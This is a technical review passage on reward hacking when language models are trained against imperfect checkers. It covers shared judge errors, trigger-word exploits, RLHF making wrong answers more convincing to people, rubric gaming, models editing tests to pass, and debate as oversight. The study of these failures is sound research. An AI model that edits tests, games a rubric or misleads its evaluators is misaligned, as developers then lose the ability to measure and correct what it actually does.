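If three checkers each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting doesn't help when they all miss the same exploit. In the earlier example, exploits replaced one output in eight, and true accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. If every checker accepts those exploits, measured accuracy rises to 82.5%, and collecting more checks only makes developers more certain of that wrong figure.

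Partly shared errors put a limit on what a panel can add. If the errors of k checkers have an average correlation of r, the panel provides as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent checkers, which can never exceed 1/r. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a ten-judge panel at 3.51 independent judges, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

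In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy does when its checker has a blind spot. They trained models on arithmetic problems with an exact checker and with flawed versions of it. One flawed version accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker.

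A response can open with "Certainly!" and still solve the problem. But to use the word "python", the model wrote code and made up its output, so the reward reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, and learning stalled. They then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policies trained with it were worse.

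False negatives were less dangerous. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Rule-based checkers for maths mostly err by producing false negatives. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TinyV* that these checkers often reject correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. These errors slow training, but a policy can't gain reward by causing them.

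Using the exact checker for some training steps limited the damage. Using it for one step in ten was enough that training which would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half the steps. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed checker then accepted every response, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the exact checker.

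### When training makes the checker worse

Training can also raise a checker's error rate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and compared their judgements with known answers. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. The false positive rate rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

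Such a change makes old calibration misleading. Suppose the checkers' false positive and false negative rates are both 10% before training, and the false positive rate then rises to 30%. If 60% of the trained policy's outputs are correct, 66% will pass. Developers who correct for the original error rates would estimate that 70% are correct. To avoid this mistake, they have to measure the checkers' error rates again on the trained policy's outputs, against some better standard.

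Checking outputs against a rubric of weighted criteria has the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. One language model checked the criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models judged the same responses afterwards. Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training checker had just begun to mark as satisfied and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

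| Training checker | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The checker agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria before training, but by the end, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. It typically erred by accepting responses that met only half of a two-part criterion or only mentioned the right topic.

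The rubrics themselves had a problem that the stronger checker did not solve. In the medical run with that checker, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% covered errors or things to avoid. More checks against the same rubric would not have revealed the problem, because each check could be correct on its own criterion.

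Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak checker's own score kept rising almost to the end. The signal could greatly reduce the number of checks needed if it works elsewhere, but they trained only once in each setting, and they needed the panel's judgements to show that the signal worked.

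A policy can start exploiting a flawed judge hundreds of steps into training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a rubric judge a known bias, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. If checks find no exploitation in the first few hundred steps, that is therefore weak evidence that none will start later in the run.

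Policies can learn to fool stronger judges too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Demonstrations as another trusted source

Developers can also show the policy what good work looks like. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right in the Right Way* on a task called Countdown-Code. The model must combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target, and it returns a solution file and a test file. The training reward is computed by running the returned tests, so a model can pass by editing them. The true reward is computed by running the original tests.

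Damani and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate demonstrations written by another AI model, o4-mini. Cheating appeared in 10% of the demonstrations. When they continued training with the test reward alone, the model ended up cheating in more than 96% of its outputs, even with a KL penalty.

They then added a discriminator, a second network that learns throughout training to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. The reward became the test result multiplied by the discriminator's probability that the output was a demonstration. Cheating fell to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with the original tests.

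A few bad demonstrations need not ruin this method. If some kind of output makes up a share d of the demonstrations and a share p of the policy's outputs, an ideal discriminator gives it a probability of d/(d + p). Suppose 10% of the demonstrations cheat and the policy cheats 90% of the time. Cheating then gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and honest work gets 0.9, so an honest solution that passes earns nine times as much reward as a cheating one. Cheating did increase briefly around step 30 before the discriminator suppressed it.

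An ideal discriminator would stop favouring honest work once the policy cheated as rarely as the demonstrations do, so cheating should settle at 10% or more. Cheating fell below that level with the actual discriminator, and neither the calculation nor the experiment explains why.

Multiplying the two scores was important. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, the policy could still earn the test reward by cheating.

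Bad demonstrations can do harm if developers use them only for imitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 1.2% of the demonstrations contained cheating, and two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the demonstrations by true reward removed this inherited behaviour. The discriminator method also needs a fair number of demonstrations, and Damani and colleagues leave the question of how to work with very few to future work.

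### Can debate make a check more reliable?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker models can supervise systems more capable than themselves. One of its main proposals is debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

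According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the judge could not see the text under discussion, while Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit that same year when the judge could see everything. Part of the gain may therefore come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in both studies were less accurate with a consultant who was wrong half the time than with a debate.

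*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with three other oversight games. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success in every game declined as the system grew stronger.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after help from Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

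| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Small group of people, by vote | Debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly improved people's accuracy, though it started low because about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Discussing the question after the debate did not make people any more accurate.

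Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of reward labels for programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another criticized it or agreed with it, and a weaker judge marked it right or wrong. In three of five model pairings, debate raised macro-F1, a balanced accuracy score, by 14 to 16 points over consultancy, though one of these gained 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

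In the pairings that benefited, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points while false negatives stayed about the same. False positives are the errors a policy can exploit, so reducing them is more useful than reducing false negatives. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Some evidence suggests that this carries over to training. Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 experiment as the first to show that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite another experiment in which debate training raised accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

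### One assisted check or several unassisted ones

The formula for random errors can be used to compare checks made with and without help. A judge with accuracy a has a flip probability of 1 − a, so the information in each judgement is proportional to (2a − 1)². If help raises accuracy from a to b, one assisted check gives as much information as (2b − 1)²/(2a − 1)² unassisted checks on other outputs.

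| Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Unassisted checks that one assisted check replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 9 |
| 60% | 70% | 4 |
| 70% | 80% | 2.25 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.3 |

Help is therefore worth paying for mainly when judges are close to guessing. For an expert who is already right 90% of the time, it is worth buying only if it adds less than about 30% to the price of a check. In the debates that Elasky and colleagues studied, a critique might plausibly raise J from 0.6 to 0.7. That would reduce the number of checks needed by about a quarter, so if only the number of checks matters, the critique would be worth buying if it added less than 36% to the price.

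These figures assume random errors. If unassisted judges share a blind spot, no number of them can replace one judge who has seen a good critique. Carro's participants were in roughly this position, because they were right less than half the time before the debate. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would have been right only 37% of the time. Assistance can also create a shared blind spot if one critic misses the same exploit in every check.

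Carro and colleagues also found that people who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. These confident judgements made up only 28% of the total, yet by the same formula they contain about a third more information than all the judgements counted equally. But developers who kept only the confident judgements would leave the most confusing outputs unchecked, and a policy could learn to produce confusing outputs.

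We lack data comparing checks made with and without critiques when both take the same amount of human time. The closest figures are Carro's 57.6% for one person after a debate and 43.1% for a group vote before a debate, but these come from different samples, and the researchers did not equalize the time spent. A person needs several minutes to read a debate of up to 600 words, and could instead spend that time checking more outputs or studying one more closely. A direct test would give two groups of experts the same number of hours, one with critiques and one without, then train a policy on each group's checks and compare the policies' true rewards.
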